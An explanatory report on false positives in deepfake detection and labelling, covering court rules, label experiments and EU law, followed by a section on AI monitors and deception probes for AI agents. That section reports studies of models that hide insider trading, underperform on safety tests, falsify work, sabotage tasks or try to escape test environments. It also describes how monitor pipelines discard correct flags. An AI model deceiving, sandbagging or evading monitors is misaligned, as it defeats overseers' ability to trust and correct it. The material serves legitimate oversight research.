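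Outsiders often can't tell whether a denial is a lie. Schiff and colleagues mention sex videos said to show a Malaysian deputy minister and a Brazilian governor. Observers disagreed about whether either video was authentic. A tool that is sometimes wrong can't settle such a dispute, because each side can cite the result it prefers.

The human-rights organisation WITNESS tries to fill this gap through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passes disputed files from journalists and fact-checkers to forensic experts. In 2023 the news site Rest of World used it to examine two recordings in which Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to criticise his own party. Thiagarajan said the recordings were machine-made. The experts judged one of them authentic but reached no firm conclusion about the other, which was short and noisy.

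The experts exposed one denial but couldn't do the same with a poor recording, and poor recordings are common in conflict zones. Experts also take time, and the audience may make up its mind before they finish.

These cases show that people use the tactic, but not that it works, because nobody measured what the audience believed before and after. The experiments did measure this, but only with politicians' gaffes and slurred speeches. No one knows how many people stopped believing in an atrocity because of a screenshot from a detector.

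### Deepfake claims in court

Vague doubts about evidence are harder to exploit in court, because a judge can demand reasons. In a lawsuit over a fatal 2018 crash of a Tesla using Autopilot, the victim's family wanted to question Elon Musk about a 2016 recording in which he praised the system's safety. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk couldn't remember the details and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of deepfakes. In 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for what they had said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to testify under oath for up to three hours.

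Lawyers for two men on trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 also suggested that AI might have created or altered video of their clients. The courts convicted both.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a panel of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts changes to the US federal courts' evidence rules, cites two cases in which judges stopped this kind of argument. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), the defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, but the court threw out the judgment because of that remark. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal because the demonstration would have cast doubt on all text-message screenshots without any link to the ones in the case.

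Under the distinction the judges drew in both cases, a party with evidence may argue that a particular item is fake, but it may not invite the jury to distrust everything. A social media audience has no power to enforce that distinction.

Judges treat deepfake challenges differently. The committee's minutes describe a New York appeals court that excluded a video because nobody had sufficiently shown that it was authentic. One judge dissented, objecting that the majority was making parties prove in every case that their evidence was not a deepfake. A federal court in Virginia let a witness's testimony authenticate a video despite a credible challenge. In another case, a man accused of sexual assault said that a video of the alleged assault was a deepfake, and the court let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

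Such disputes are still rare in federal courts. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges and received 931 replies, a response rate of 45%. Only 15 judges, or 1.6%, had encountered a deepfake challenge. Of those who hadn't, 82% would require some initial evidence before looking into one. The survey didn't measure how many of the challenges were honest. State courts may see more deepfake challenges, particularly in family cases, according to the committee's chair, Jesse Furman.

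Fabricated evidence also reaches the legal system. One judge described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice after making false audio or video evidence that had led to another person's indictment. A court that dismissed every claim of a deepfake as a lie would have failed the person who was indicted.

### The draft rules on alleged fakes and machine output

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video is usually enough. Delfino (2025), a law professor who proposed a change to the rule, argues that witnesses and metadata may no longer be enough to expose AI manipulation. A friend could recognise someone's face in a deepfake because the forger copied it.

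The committee has drafted an additional Rule 901(c). A party that calls an item an AI fabrication must first present enough evidence, beyond the accusation itself, for a reasonable person to agree. If the party succeeds, whoever offered the item must convince the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than usual, and a witness who recognises the people shown would not ordinarily be enough to meet it.

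The first step is aimed at people who falsely call real evidence fake, and the second at people who submit forgeries. The committee mentions the liar's dividend by name in its explanatory note. It argues that judges can already exclude evidence offered only to suggest that nothing can be trusted, and can stop lawyers from making that argument, as the judges did in *Peterson* and *Lee*.

It is less clear how a detector's verdict would fit into this scheme. A party trying to discredit a genuine video could run it through a commercial detector and offer a false flag as its initial evidence. The committee did not discuss that possibility at its May 2026 meeting, but members disagreed about how easy the initial requirement would be to meet. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice asked how anyone could meet it if good deepfakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, the law professor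 Daniel Capra, answered that the device a file came from, or its place among other files, could reveal a forgery. Furman thought a defendant's sworn statement that he wasn't the person in the video might be enough, but Capra replied that a simple claim would not be.

If a flag did get through, the second step would depend on the base rate of fakes. In the earlier example with 2% fakes, a flagged item was 65% likely to be fake. If the same figures applied to recordings offered in court, a judge with no evidence except the flag would exclude the recording, and would be wrong about a third of the time. If a credible eyewitness multiplied the odds of authenticity by ten, the chance of a fake would fall to about 16% and the judge would admit the recording. A judge who weighs the flag with the other evidence is therefore in a much better position than one who relies on the flag alone.

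Another draft rule, Rule 707, covers AI output that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person. The committee's example is a program that compares two works of art, and a detector's finding that a video is fake seems to qualify too. The party would have to show that the system used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case, which would ordinarily require an expert. In exceptional cases, convincing tests with low error rates could take the expert's place.

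Judges would ask whether the developers had validated the detector in conditions like those of the case, and whether anyone independent had tested it. Many detectors would have difficulty meeting these criteria. The open-source detectors in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* did far worse on files that had circulated online than on the benchmarks their developers used, and a trial exhibit is more likely to resemble the circulated files.

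The two drafts may not fit together perfectly. The ordinary evidence rules mostly don't bind judges when they decide whether evidence is admissible, so a flag that Rule 707 would keep from a jury might still influence a judge deciding whether a recording is authentic.

Neither draft is close to becoming law. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Some critics feared that it would let courts admit AI evidence with no expert at all. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study a revised version further instead of publishing it. The body that oversees the committee also took no action the following month, according to the law firm Proskauer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the rule could not take effect for more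 than three years.

Rule 901(c) has not reached public comment. Several committee members thought it premature because there were so few cases, and one pointed out that offering a deepfake as evidence is already a crime, which deters people. Shapiro warned that the rule could encourage parties to raise deepfake claims, delay trials and force the government to hire experts routinely. Others, including the federal public defender on the committee, wanted to publish it before the problem arrived. Both sides have a point, because a rule with a low initial threshold would give liars a formal way to challenge genuine evidence, but without a rule, jurors would have to judge skilled forgeries they can't recognise.

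The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 to ask technical experts and trial lawyers whether either rule was needed. In its submission, *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, LCJ, a group that represents companies and defence lawyers, also asked how the rules could be made workable as the technology changes. That month OpenAI and Meta warned that deepfakes could make it harder for US courts to establish what is genuine, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

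For now, judges have to work with existing rules. *Deepfakes in Court*, an article on national security cases, recommends a hearing on disputed recordings long before trial. The judge would admit a recording only after weighing its value as evidence against the risk of unfair prejudice, and the jury would then decide whether it was authentic. Mitchell, writing in a Berkeley law journal, notes that professional conduct rules already forbid lawyers to raise arguments with no basis in fact, and that judges can remind lawyers of this and issue standing orders that bar them from making unsupported claims of AI manipulation in front of a jury.

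## Which label designs and rules reduce the damage?

Platforms label millions of posts without hearing from anyone, whereas a judge can make a lawyer justify the claim that a recording is fake before the jury hears it. Platforms therefore have to limit the damage through how they design labels and correct mistakes. Some designs reduce the number of genuine items that get a label, while others soften the effect of a wrong label or help the poster get the label removed. Researchers have mostly tested these designs on fakes, so their effect on a wrongly labelled photograph often has to be inferred.

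### Choosing the words

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did an unrelated task, and then said whether they believed the post's claim.

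In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in the claim by 0.14 standard deviations compared with no label. "False" lowered it by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27, although only the gap between "Manipulated" and "AI-generated" was statistically significant. "AI-generated" did not measurably change people's willingness to share the post, while the other labels reduced it. In the second experiment, the largest drop in belief (0.34) came from a label with two messages, that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people.

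Stronger wording therefore works better on misleading images, but it also makes each mistake worse. Suppose a label lowers belief by the same amount *e* in any item that carries it, and a share *q* of the labels are right. On average, each label does *qe* of good and (1 − *q*)*e* of harm, a net gain of *e*(2*q* − 1). Switching from "AI-generated" to "Manipulated" roughly doubles *e*. That would roughly double a net gain in the earlier pool with 2% fakes, where 65% of flags were right, but roughly double a net loss in the pool with 0.2% fakes, where 15% were right. If wrongly doubting a genuine photograph is three times as bad as believing a fake, labels do net harm unless more than 75% of them are right. A platform should therefore keep words like "manipulated" for items that somebody has checked.

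Milder wording doesn't remove the harm. People who saw an "AI-generated" label said it helped them at least somewhat to understand whether the content was true, although the label described only how the image was made. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that wrong labels could reduce trust in authentic material and call for tests on images that don't mislead.

A more exact label might do less damage. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, the label "AI-generated" caused no significant doubt among readers who had first learned that AI had only polished a journalist's text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which helps companies follow the EU's labelling rules, offers one icon with the word "generated" and another with "modified". In user tests in several member states, people found icons with these words clearer than icons without words. The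 Commission's summary of the tests does not mention any icons on untouched photographs.

Adding detail to a label doesn't necessarily change what people believe. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 students six AI images with labels of three lengths. The shortest label said only that the image was AI-generated. The next added a description and the name of the AI model, and the longest warned that the image might not accurately represent real events. The students found the longest label the clearest and most informative, but label length had no significant effect on how believable they found the images or whether they wanted to share them. More detail therefore seems to reduce engagement little, but in this small study even an explicit warning did not reduce belief significantly more than the shortest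 label.

### Admitting uncertainty

A platform that prints the same label on everything above a detector's threshold hides how much the scores vary. The detector in the earlier examples flagged 90% of fakes and 1% of genuine items at a low threshold, and 50% of fakes and 0.1% of genuine items at a high one. Applied to a million posts, 2% of them fake, it gives the following results:

| Score | Fakes | Genuine posts | Share that are fake |
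|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 10,000 | 980 | 91% |
| Between the two thresholds | 8,000 | 8,820 | 48% |

A single label at the low threshold would treat both groups alike. A platform could instead label the first group "AI-generated" and either label the second "possibly AI-generated" or leave it unlabelled. The better choice for the second group depends on how common fakes are. If only 0.2% of posts were fake, 8% of the second group would be fake, so labelling it "possibly AI-generated" would cast doubt on about 11 genuine posts for each fake. Leaving the group unlabelled would then be better, although 800 fakes would go unlabelled.

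Forecasting research offers some support for showing probabilities. In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, adding the chance of frost to a forecast improved compliance. The evidence for AI labels is much thinner. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes a mock social media feed in which viewers could open a panel showing a detector's confidence, training data and measured accuracy. Of the 15 viewers who tried it, 12 believed that the system could identify AI content accurately. One admitted to not understanding the methods behind a verdict but added, "It does appear very confident though." Another asked what would happen if the detector was wrong about real content. The study could not show this, because the detector had correctly flagged every AI image used in it.

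A panel saying that 96% of the detector's flags are right would accurately report its own test but give viewers far too much confidence. In that test, the detector caught 73 of 100 fully generated images and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 real ones. At the same error rates, only 33% of its flags would be right in a feed where 2% of images are fake. On images that AI had partly edited, it caught 35 of 100 and wrongly flagged 6 of 100 originals, so only 11% of its flags would be right in that feed. Viewers need an estimate for the feed they are looking at, and the platform can provide one only if it knows roughly how common fakes are there.

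It also helps to tell viewers what kind of evidence a verdict is based on. Companies that sign the European Commission's code agree to disclose, where technically feasible, whether a result comes from metadata, a watermark or "forensic detection", meaning a judgement based on appearance. With this disclosure, Gemini users could tell whether an answer was based on a watermark or on the picture's appearance.

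The Code also allows signatories to withhold the least reliable results from the public. Its drafters judged that forensic detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements, so companies that offer them may restrict the results to verified experts such as fact-checkers, researchers and the police. They may do the same with watermark checks on plain text, which are less reliable than checks on images. These restrictions would make it harder for a liar to keep trying detectors until one gives the result they want. They would also prevent ordinary people from using the results to defend a genuine video, and they wouldn't affect free detectors from companies that haven't signed the Code.

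### Higher thresholds and human reviewers

Raising the detector's threshold is the simplest way to protect genuine material from false flags, but it lets more fakes through. A platform that wants to catch those fakes can keep the threshold low and have people review the flags.

Reviewers who only look at the picture give limited help. In research on earlier generators described by Kellogg Insight, people recognised 76% of AI images and mistook 26% of real ones for AI. If reviewers with those error rates checked the 27,800 flags from the pool with 2% fakes, and their mistakes were independent of the detector's, they would confirm 13,680 right flags and 2,548 wrong ones. Precision would rise from 65% to 84%, but the reviewers would also reject nearly a quarter of the correct flags. In the pool with 0.2% fakes, about two-thirds of the labels they confirmed would still be wrong. Checking the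 27,800 flags at a minute each would take over 460 hours per million posts. The gain in precision would be smaller if blur or odd lighting misled both the detector and the reviewers.

Reviewers can do much better if they ask for the original file, search for other pictures of the event or check whether the image appeared online before its supposed date. These checks take far longer than a minute, so they make sense mainly for posts that many people will see or that could serve as evidence. They also make sense for posts that a platform is about to remove or demote, because a mistake would then make the uploader lose an audience as well as some credibility.

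### Appeals and corrections

An appeal corrects a wrong label only after people have seen it. Timmermans's video lost credibility after a false accusation and had not regained it three days later. Quietly removing a label doesn't reach the people who saw it, but a visible notice that the label was a mistake might. Hameleers and Marquart's experiment didn't test a retraction of the false fact-check, so it can't show how much belief a correction would restore.

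Appeals also help a platform estimate its error rate. If it applies 100,000 labels and upholds 2,000 appeals, at least 2% of the labels were wrong. If only one in five uploaders with wrong labels on their content appealed, and all of them won, the true figure would be 10%. Publishing these counts would let outsiders estimate the share of the platform's labels that are correct, which a laboratory accuracy figure doesn't provide.

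In *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels*, Leibowicz (2024), head of AI and media integrity at the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes how Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI info" after complaints about minor edits. Unlike the old wording, the new wording is accurate for a photograph from which someone has removed a speck of dust with an AI tool. But it is equally accurate for an image generated entirely by AI, so the label became safer for photographers but less useful to viewers. Leibowicz complains that the companies with the most access to real users seldom publish detailed data on how labels affect those users, which makes it hard to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

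Leibowicz also objects to Meta's plan to consider the amount of editing, because a fake Joe Biden speech could mislead people even if AI had generated only one word of it, an obscenity. By the same reasoning, heavy editing may leave a photograph's meaning unchanged.

### Marking what is real

Cameras and news organisations can also mark genuine items. A camera that signs its metadata lets a platform tell viewers that a file came from a camera, which directly counters false positives. Suppose 10% of genuine items carry such a signature and only 0.1% of fakes do, perhaps because a forger photographed a screen. A valid signature then multiplies the odds that an item is genuine by 100. In the pool with 2% fakes, a flagged item is 65% likely to be fake, and a valid signature lowers that chance to about 2%.

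Few items would have this protection at first. Old cameras can't sign pictures, and screenshots don't copy metadata. LeeYouk cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found that platforms commonly stripped provenance signals from AI-generated uploads. The same practice would remove a photographer's signed metadata. That metadata may also name the author, which is dangerous for a witness filming the police or an army. A signature could verify that a picture came from a camera without naming the owner, but a key that never changes could still link one person's pictures to each other.

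As marks become common, people may also start to suspect genuine items that lack one. In a feed of 1,000 items, 20 of them fake, the chance that an unmarked item is fake depends on how many genuine items carry a mark, assuming that no fake does:

| Genuine items with a mark | Unmarked genuine items | Chance that an unmarked item is fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 980 | 2% |
| 50% | 490 | 4% |
| 90% | 98 | 17% |
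| 99% | 10 | 67% |

While adoption is low, a missing mark means almost nothing. The danger comes when adoption is nearly complete, because the few items still unmarked include those from people with old phones or good reasons to stay anonymous. Viewers may also react to a missing mark long before the probabilities justify it, as participants did in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment with "TRUE" stamps.

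A signature on footage doesn't prove that the caption is accurate, although a signed date would help people check whether old footage has been reposted as new.

### Notes, fact-checks and credits

Added context can correct errors that an AI label doesn't address, such as a false caption on a real photograph. Platforms get this context from professional fact-checkers or from their users. On X, over 100,000 volunteers could write and rate Community Notes by 2024, and X shows a note only if raters from different political sides agree on it, according to Leibowicz. Volunteers can use a note to explain that a picture is real but old, or that its AI label is wrong. The agreement rule keeps out many partisan notes, but it may also leave a post without a note when the evidence embarrasses one side.

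Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues (2025), in *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation*, tested whether it matters who issues a correction. They showed 1,018 Dutch adults a post with an AI-generated image and a false claim about climate change or immigration. Some saw no correction. Others saw one, attributed to an AI system, fact-checkers or other users, which said that the image was AI-generated and the claim misleading.

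On a scale from 1 to 7, the average credibility of the image was 3.72 with no correction, 3.50 with the AI label, 3.46 with the fact-check and 3.33 with the community note. These reductions were not statistically significant, but they were 0.13 to 0.23 standard deviations, about the size of the effects that Wittenberg and colleagues found for belief in a claim. With roughly 250 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect effects that small, so it is weak evidence that corrections fail.

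For the immigration posts alone, the community note significantly lowered belief in the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. The note also reduced the image's credibility most among people with strong anti-immigration views, who were otherwise inclined to believe it. This finding comes from half of the sample and is one of many comparisons, so it needs repeating. All the images were fake, so the study did not test whether a note could restore belief in a genuine one.

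In LeeYouk's feed, the people who posted images supplied the context. Fifteen creators acted as a magazine editor and uploaded three images about a conflict between the United States and Iran, with notes from fictional reporters on how AI had been used. For each image, they recorded the technique and could add its purpose, the source image and the area that AI had changed. Such a record would let a photographer show that AI had only removed a speck of dust.

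However, the creators made many mistakes even though they had no reason to lie. For a fully generated picture of an airstrike, nine chose "scene simulation", two chose "visual enhancement" and one chose "audio cleanup". For another image, three linked to an AI chat log as evidence, but all three logs were from a different task. Uploading the three posts took a median of 17 minutes, and seven creators found the crediting time-consuming.

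Honest credits may not restore belief either. Fifteen viewers made 135 judgements of posts in the feed, and in 26 of them they were comfortable with the disclosure but didn't trust the image. That distrust may be sensible when the picture is generated. It is more of a problem for someone who declares a small edit to a real photograph, because Schilke and Reimann, cited by LeeYouk, found across 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less.

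### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules. Its Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how regulators should read it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. Companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in a machine-readable form and provide a way to detect the marks. Organisations and professionals who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that they did so. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

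Under an amendment, generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, judged the voluntary Code of Practice adequate in July 2026. Companies can therefore use it to show that they comply. The code generally requires both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither meets all the legal requirements alone.

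These rules cover some wrong labels on genuine material. The marking and detection system must be reliable, which the European Commission defines as accurately distinguishing AI content from other content. Under the Code, companies must therefore measure their detectors' errors on material with and without their mark. The Code sets no maximum false-positive rate. Companies must also test whether an attacker could copy a mark, and copying a watermark onto a genuine photograph would be an effective way to discredit it. Anyone who checks an item can ask for a signed record of the result, tied to the exact file and the time. Such a record would expose an invented verdict, but it wouldn't have helped with the photograph from Israel in 2023, because the detector really did flag it wrongly.

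Article 50 also reduces false positives by exempting standard editing from the duty to mark. The Commission's examples include reducing noise, removing dust spots from a dirty lens, and deleting a background. Two of the complaints against Instagram, over the Istanbul street scene and the background removers, involved such edits. Removing a person or an object needs a mark if it changes the meaning of the picture. This test is closer to Leibowicz's concern than one based on the amount of editing. But the exemption only removes a duty, so an editing program may still add a mark and a platform may still turn it into a label.

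The largest gap is that a platform that only passes on other people's posts has no labelling duty under Article 50, although the Commission encourages it to preserve marks. On this reading, Instagram does not breach Article 50 when it wrongly labels a user's photograph. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a national regulator, so the photographer could complain about an AI company's faulty detector, but probably not about Instagram's label. The law also does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so many hoaxers have no duty to declare a fake.

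The Code's section on visible labels offers limited help when genuine material is wrongly labelled. Signatories must review well-supported reports of such errors, but the Code only encourages them to provide a way to submit those reports. They must also correct breaches of Article 50, but calling a real photograph AI-generated is arguably not a breach, since the article requires labels on fakes and doesn't forbid them on genuine material. These provisions apply to companies that label their own AI content, not to platforms that label other people's posts. A publisher unsure whether an edit needs a label risks a fine for omitting it, but apparently faces no penalty under Article 50 for adding one unnecessarily.

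California's AI Transparency Act requires the companies it covers to embed hidden disclosures in generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a visible one, according to LeeYouk. These duties apply to the output of generators, so they don't give photographers a remedy when a platform mislabels their work. A US federal AI Labeling Act, proposed in 2023, would also have covered generated content. China's labelling rules date from September 2025. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal scholarship site, lists China, India and the EU as having passed laws to make synthetic media easier to detect.

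### Imperfect labels or proof of authenticity?

Supporters of labels can argue that even imperfect labeling does some good. Labels lowered belief in misleading images in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, and in the German experiment they also slightly raised belief in real photographs. Waiting for perfect detectors would mean having no labels for years while generators improve. Article 50 reflects this view by requiring marks to be reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

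Critics can answer that the benefits are spread thinly, while the harm of a wrong label falls on one person who did nothing wrong. At a workshop in March 2024, some industry participants told Leibowicz's organisation that most of the labels they had tested did more harm than good and made people distrust accurate content. They were describing their own user research, which outsiders can't check. Pfänder and Altay found that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, which also favours putting effort into confirming what is real. A system that marks authentic items can leave a genuine photograph unmarked, but it doesn't label the photographer's work as fake.

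Whether to show a label to the public depends largely on the evidence behind it. A label based on an intact watermark is rarely wrong about AI use, so there is a good case for showing it, with wording that describes how much AI did. A label based on appearance can easily be wrong more often than right where fakes are rare, so the case for giving it only to trained reviewers is stronger. Neither approach helps a witness with an old phone much, because their genuine video carries no signature and may be blurred enough to look synthetic. Somebody has to verify that video by finding the street, footage from other cameras and people who were there.

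## What follows for AI systems that check the outputs of other AI systems?

AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as writing software with little supervision, produce far more text than people can read. The companies that develop them therefore use AI monitors to check the agents' outputs or actions and flag any that look deceptive or unsafe. Like image detectors, these monitors flag some honest material and miss some deceptive material.

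### How a monitor works

Many monitors are language models that read a transcript of an AI agent's work and judge whether it misbehaved. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of such monitors, compares asking them for only a yes or no with asking them to also quote the passage that supports a yes. A quotation gives a reviewer something to check, unlike a bare yes or the word "AI" on a photograph.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers usually train one. They feed the model a simple statement, such as a fact about blue whales, as if it were the model's own reply. Before some copies they put an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and before others an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The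 probe learns to tell the two groups apart, and because the statement is the same in both, only the effect of the instruction can distinguish them. The researchers also leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

People or other models then act on the flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted, with human reviewers examining the flagged ones and deciding how to respond. Other monitors intervene immediately. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built a classifier that blocks an agent's action, ends the task and alerts a person if the agent seems to be trying to escape a test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). A false alarm from the first kind of monitor wastes a reviewer's time,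 and one from the second kind also ends the agent's task.

### How often deception probes are wrong

Much recent work on probes starts from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), who tested a probe on models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. The probe scored above 0.96 on the polygraph report's accuracy index, so it nearly always rated a deceptive reply as more suspicious than an honest one. But Natarajan and colleagues report that it sometimes flagged completely honest replies, and that later researchers found such probes often flagged fiction and role-play.

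Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with the same instructions on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and tested it on ten datasets of honest and deceptive replies. Its average index was 0.689, where guessing would score 0.5. On one dataset, in which models were pressured to contradict facts they knew, it scored 0.374, meaning it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies.

Probes trained on the same kind of material as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections, so the information was present in the activations. A general-purpose probe often missed it, much as image detectors do worse on pictures from unfamiliar sources. Matching the training instruction to the type of deception raised the average score to 0.797, but the researchers picked the best match after seeing the results. They advise companies to decide which kinds of deception worry them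 most and build probes for those.

A monitor can have an excellent index and still have a poor catch rate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on agents that falsified their work under pressure. The probe had an index of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs when its threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of ordinary turns, and 18.9% when the threshold allowed them on 1%. The index averages performance over every possible threshold, but a monitor that must rarely raise false alarms can use only the strictest ones.

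Other monitors may do worse under the same restriction. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared several at a 1% false-positive rate on agents that had begun to sabotage a task. The best probe for each agent flagged more of the sabotaging steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 did, and more than the agent did when asked to monitor itself or report on its own conduct.

### Ten deceptive outputs in 100,000

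Suppose a company's AI agents produce 100,000 outputs a day, ten of them deceptive. A monitor that catches 90% of the deceptive outputs and flags 1% of the honest ones would correctly flag nine outputs and wrongly flag about 1,000. Only about 0.9% of its flags would be correct, because deceptive outputs are rare.

| Monitor | Deceptive outputs caught | Honest outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
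|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, flags 1% of honest outputs | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 50%, flags 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Catches 90%, flags 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Probe from *AgentDecept*, flagging 2% | 6 | 2,000 | 0.3% |
| Probe from *AgentDecept*, flagging 1% | 2 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

The last two rows overstate the probe's performance, because its false-positive rate is per turn and its catch rate is per run. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of turns and its errors are independent, an honest run of 50 turns has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag.

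A monitor that catches 90% of deceptive outputs can wrongly flag no more than about one honest output in 11,000 if half of its flags are to be right. Researchers can't set a threshold that strict with the usual amount of test data. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduced Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, set the alarm threshold with 1,000 ordinary exchanges. That is enough to set a false-flag rate of 1%, at which ten of the exchanges would be flagged. But even if none were flagged, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 300 false flags a day in the example.

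### By the hundredth false alarm

At three minutes each, the flags from the first monitor in the table take about 50 hours a day to read. Among 100 flags, a reviewer will find fewer than one deceptive output on average, and she has a 39% chance of finding none. If she dismissed every flag without reading it, she would be right more than 99% of the time but would miss every deceptive output the monitor had caught.

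No published study seems to have measured what reviewers of AI transcripts do at that point, so any answer rests on analogy with other alarms. The alarm that slowed the students in Dixon and colleagues' experiment was right 40 times out of 72. American tornado warnings are right about a quarter of the time. The monitor in the example is right less than once in 100 flags, so it seems reasonable to expect its reviewers to become slower and less careful.

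A more sensitive monitor flags more deceptive outputs, but the company can end up finding fewer of them if false alarms tire its reviewers. Suppose a rested reviewer recognises 90% of the real cases she reads. With the stricter monitor in the table's second row, she would find 4.5 of the ten deceptive outputs a day. The sensitive monitor sends her nine real cases, so it does better only if she still recognises more than half of them after reading ten times as many false alarms.

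Small improvements to the false-positive rate probably wouldn't help. LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slightly lower false-alarm rate did not significantly change how people followed advice on salting roads. Cutting the monitor's false flags from 1,000 to 900 a day would change little for the reviewer.

A second automated check can reduce the queue by much more. Anthropic screens conversations with its public models this way. A classifier that uses little compute checks everything, and a stronger one checks only what the first has flagged. The first can have more false positives because its flags don't lead directly to a refusal. If the second check in the worked example also caught 90% of deceptive outputs and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, with errors independent of the first's, about eight correct flags and ten wrong ones would reach a person. Independence is a strong assumption, since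 both models may wrongly flag the same short story as a lie.

### When nobody knows which flags are false

The calculation assumes that someone can eventually tell deceptive outputs from honest ones. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack the examples they would need to test a detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by causing a false belief. They identify three reasons why a false statement may not be strategic deception.

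The deceptive behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect deceives birds without intending to, and a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may also have no intention to deceive. To find out, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the model adapts its behaviour to what the other party believes.

Role-play also makes it harder to judge whether a detection is correct. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false assurance the test was designed to elicit, but added descriptions of its ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues showed models such instructions and asked whether they were likely to encounter them in real use, the larger and newer models mostly called them implausible. A probe that flags the reply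 is correct if role-played lies count as deception, and raises a false alarm if they don't.

Instructions can also change what a model seems to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini admit that it wasn't. They think its claim to be Qwen is better described as an honest mistake than as a lie.

These doubts extend to measured error rates. Suppose researchers test a monitor on 10,000 outputs they have labelled honest, but 50 are really deceptive and the monitor catches 45 of those. They will count these 45 detections as false alarms, which adds 0.45 percentage points to the measured false-positive rate. That hardly matters if the true rate is 10%, but it makes a rate of 0.01% impossible to confirm.

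Detecting statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, might be easier, because models produce more of them. Smith and colleagues note that this still requires knowing what the model believes. Researchers can also rely on the reasoning that many models write before they answer, since a written plan to deceive is usually unambiguous. But a test built this way would count deception as honest if the written reasoning didn't reveal it, so a monitor that detected that deception would appear to be wrong.

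### What developers report about their own monitors

Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company monitors the agents its staff use. The two main monitors each flagged about 1% of the traffic they read. A second stage discarded 95% of one monitor's flags, and a summarising tool then picked out the most worrying cases. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

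The pipeline protects reviewers from fatigue, but it can also discard correct flags. The model twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. A monitor flagged both incidents, but the later stages did not pass them on to a person, probably because Anthropic had tuned those stages to look for more dangerous behaviour. Because the 95% includes these two correct flags and perhaps others, it is not a false-positive rate.

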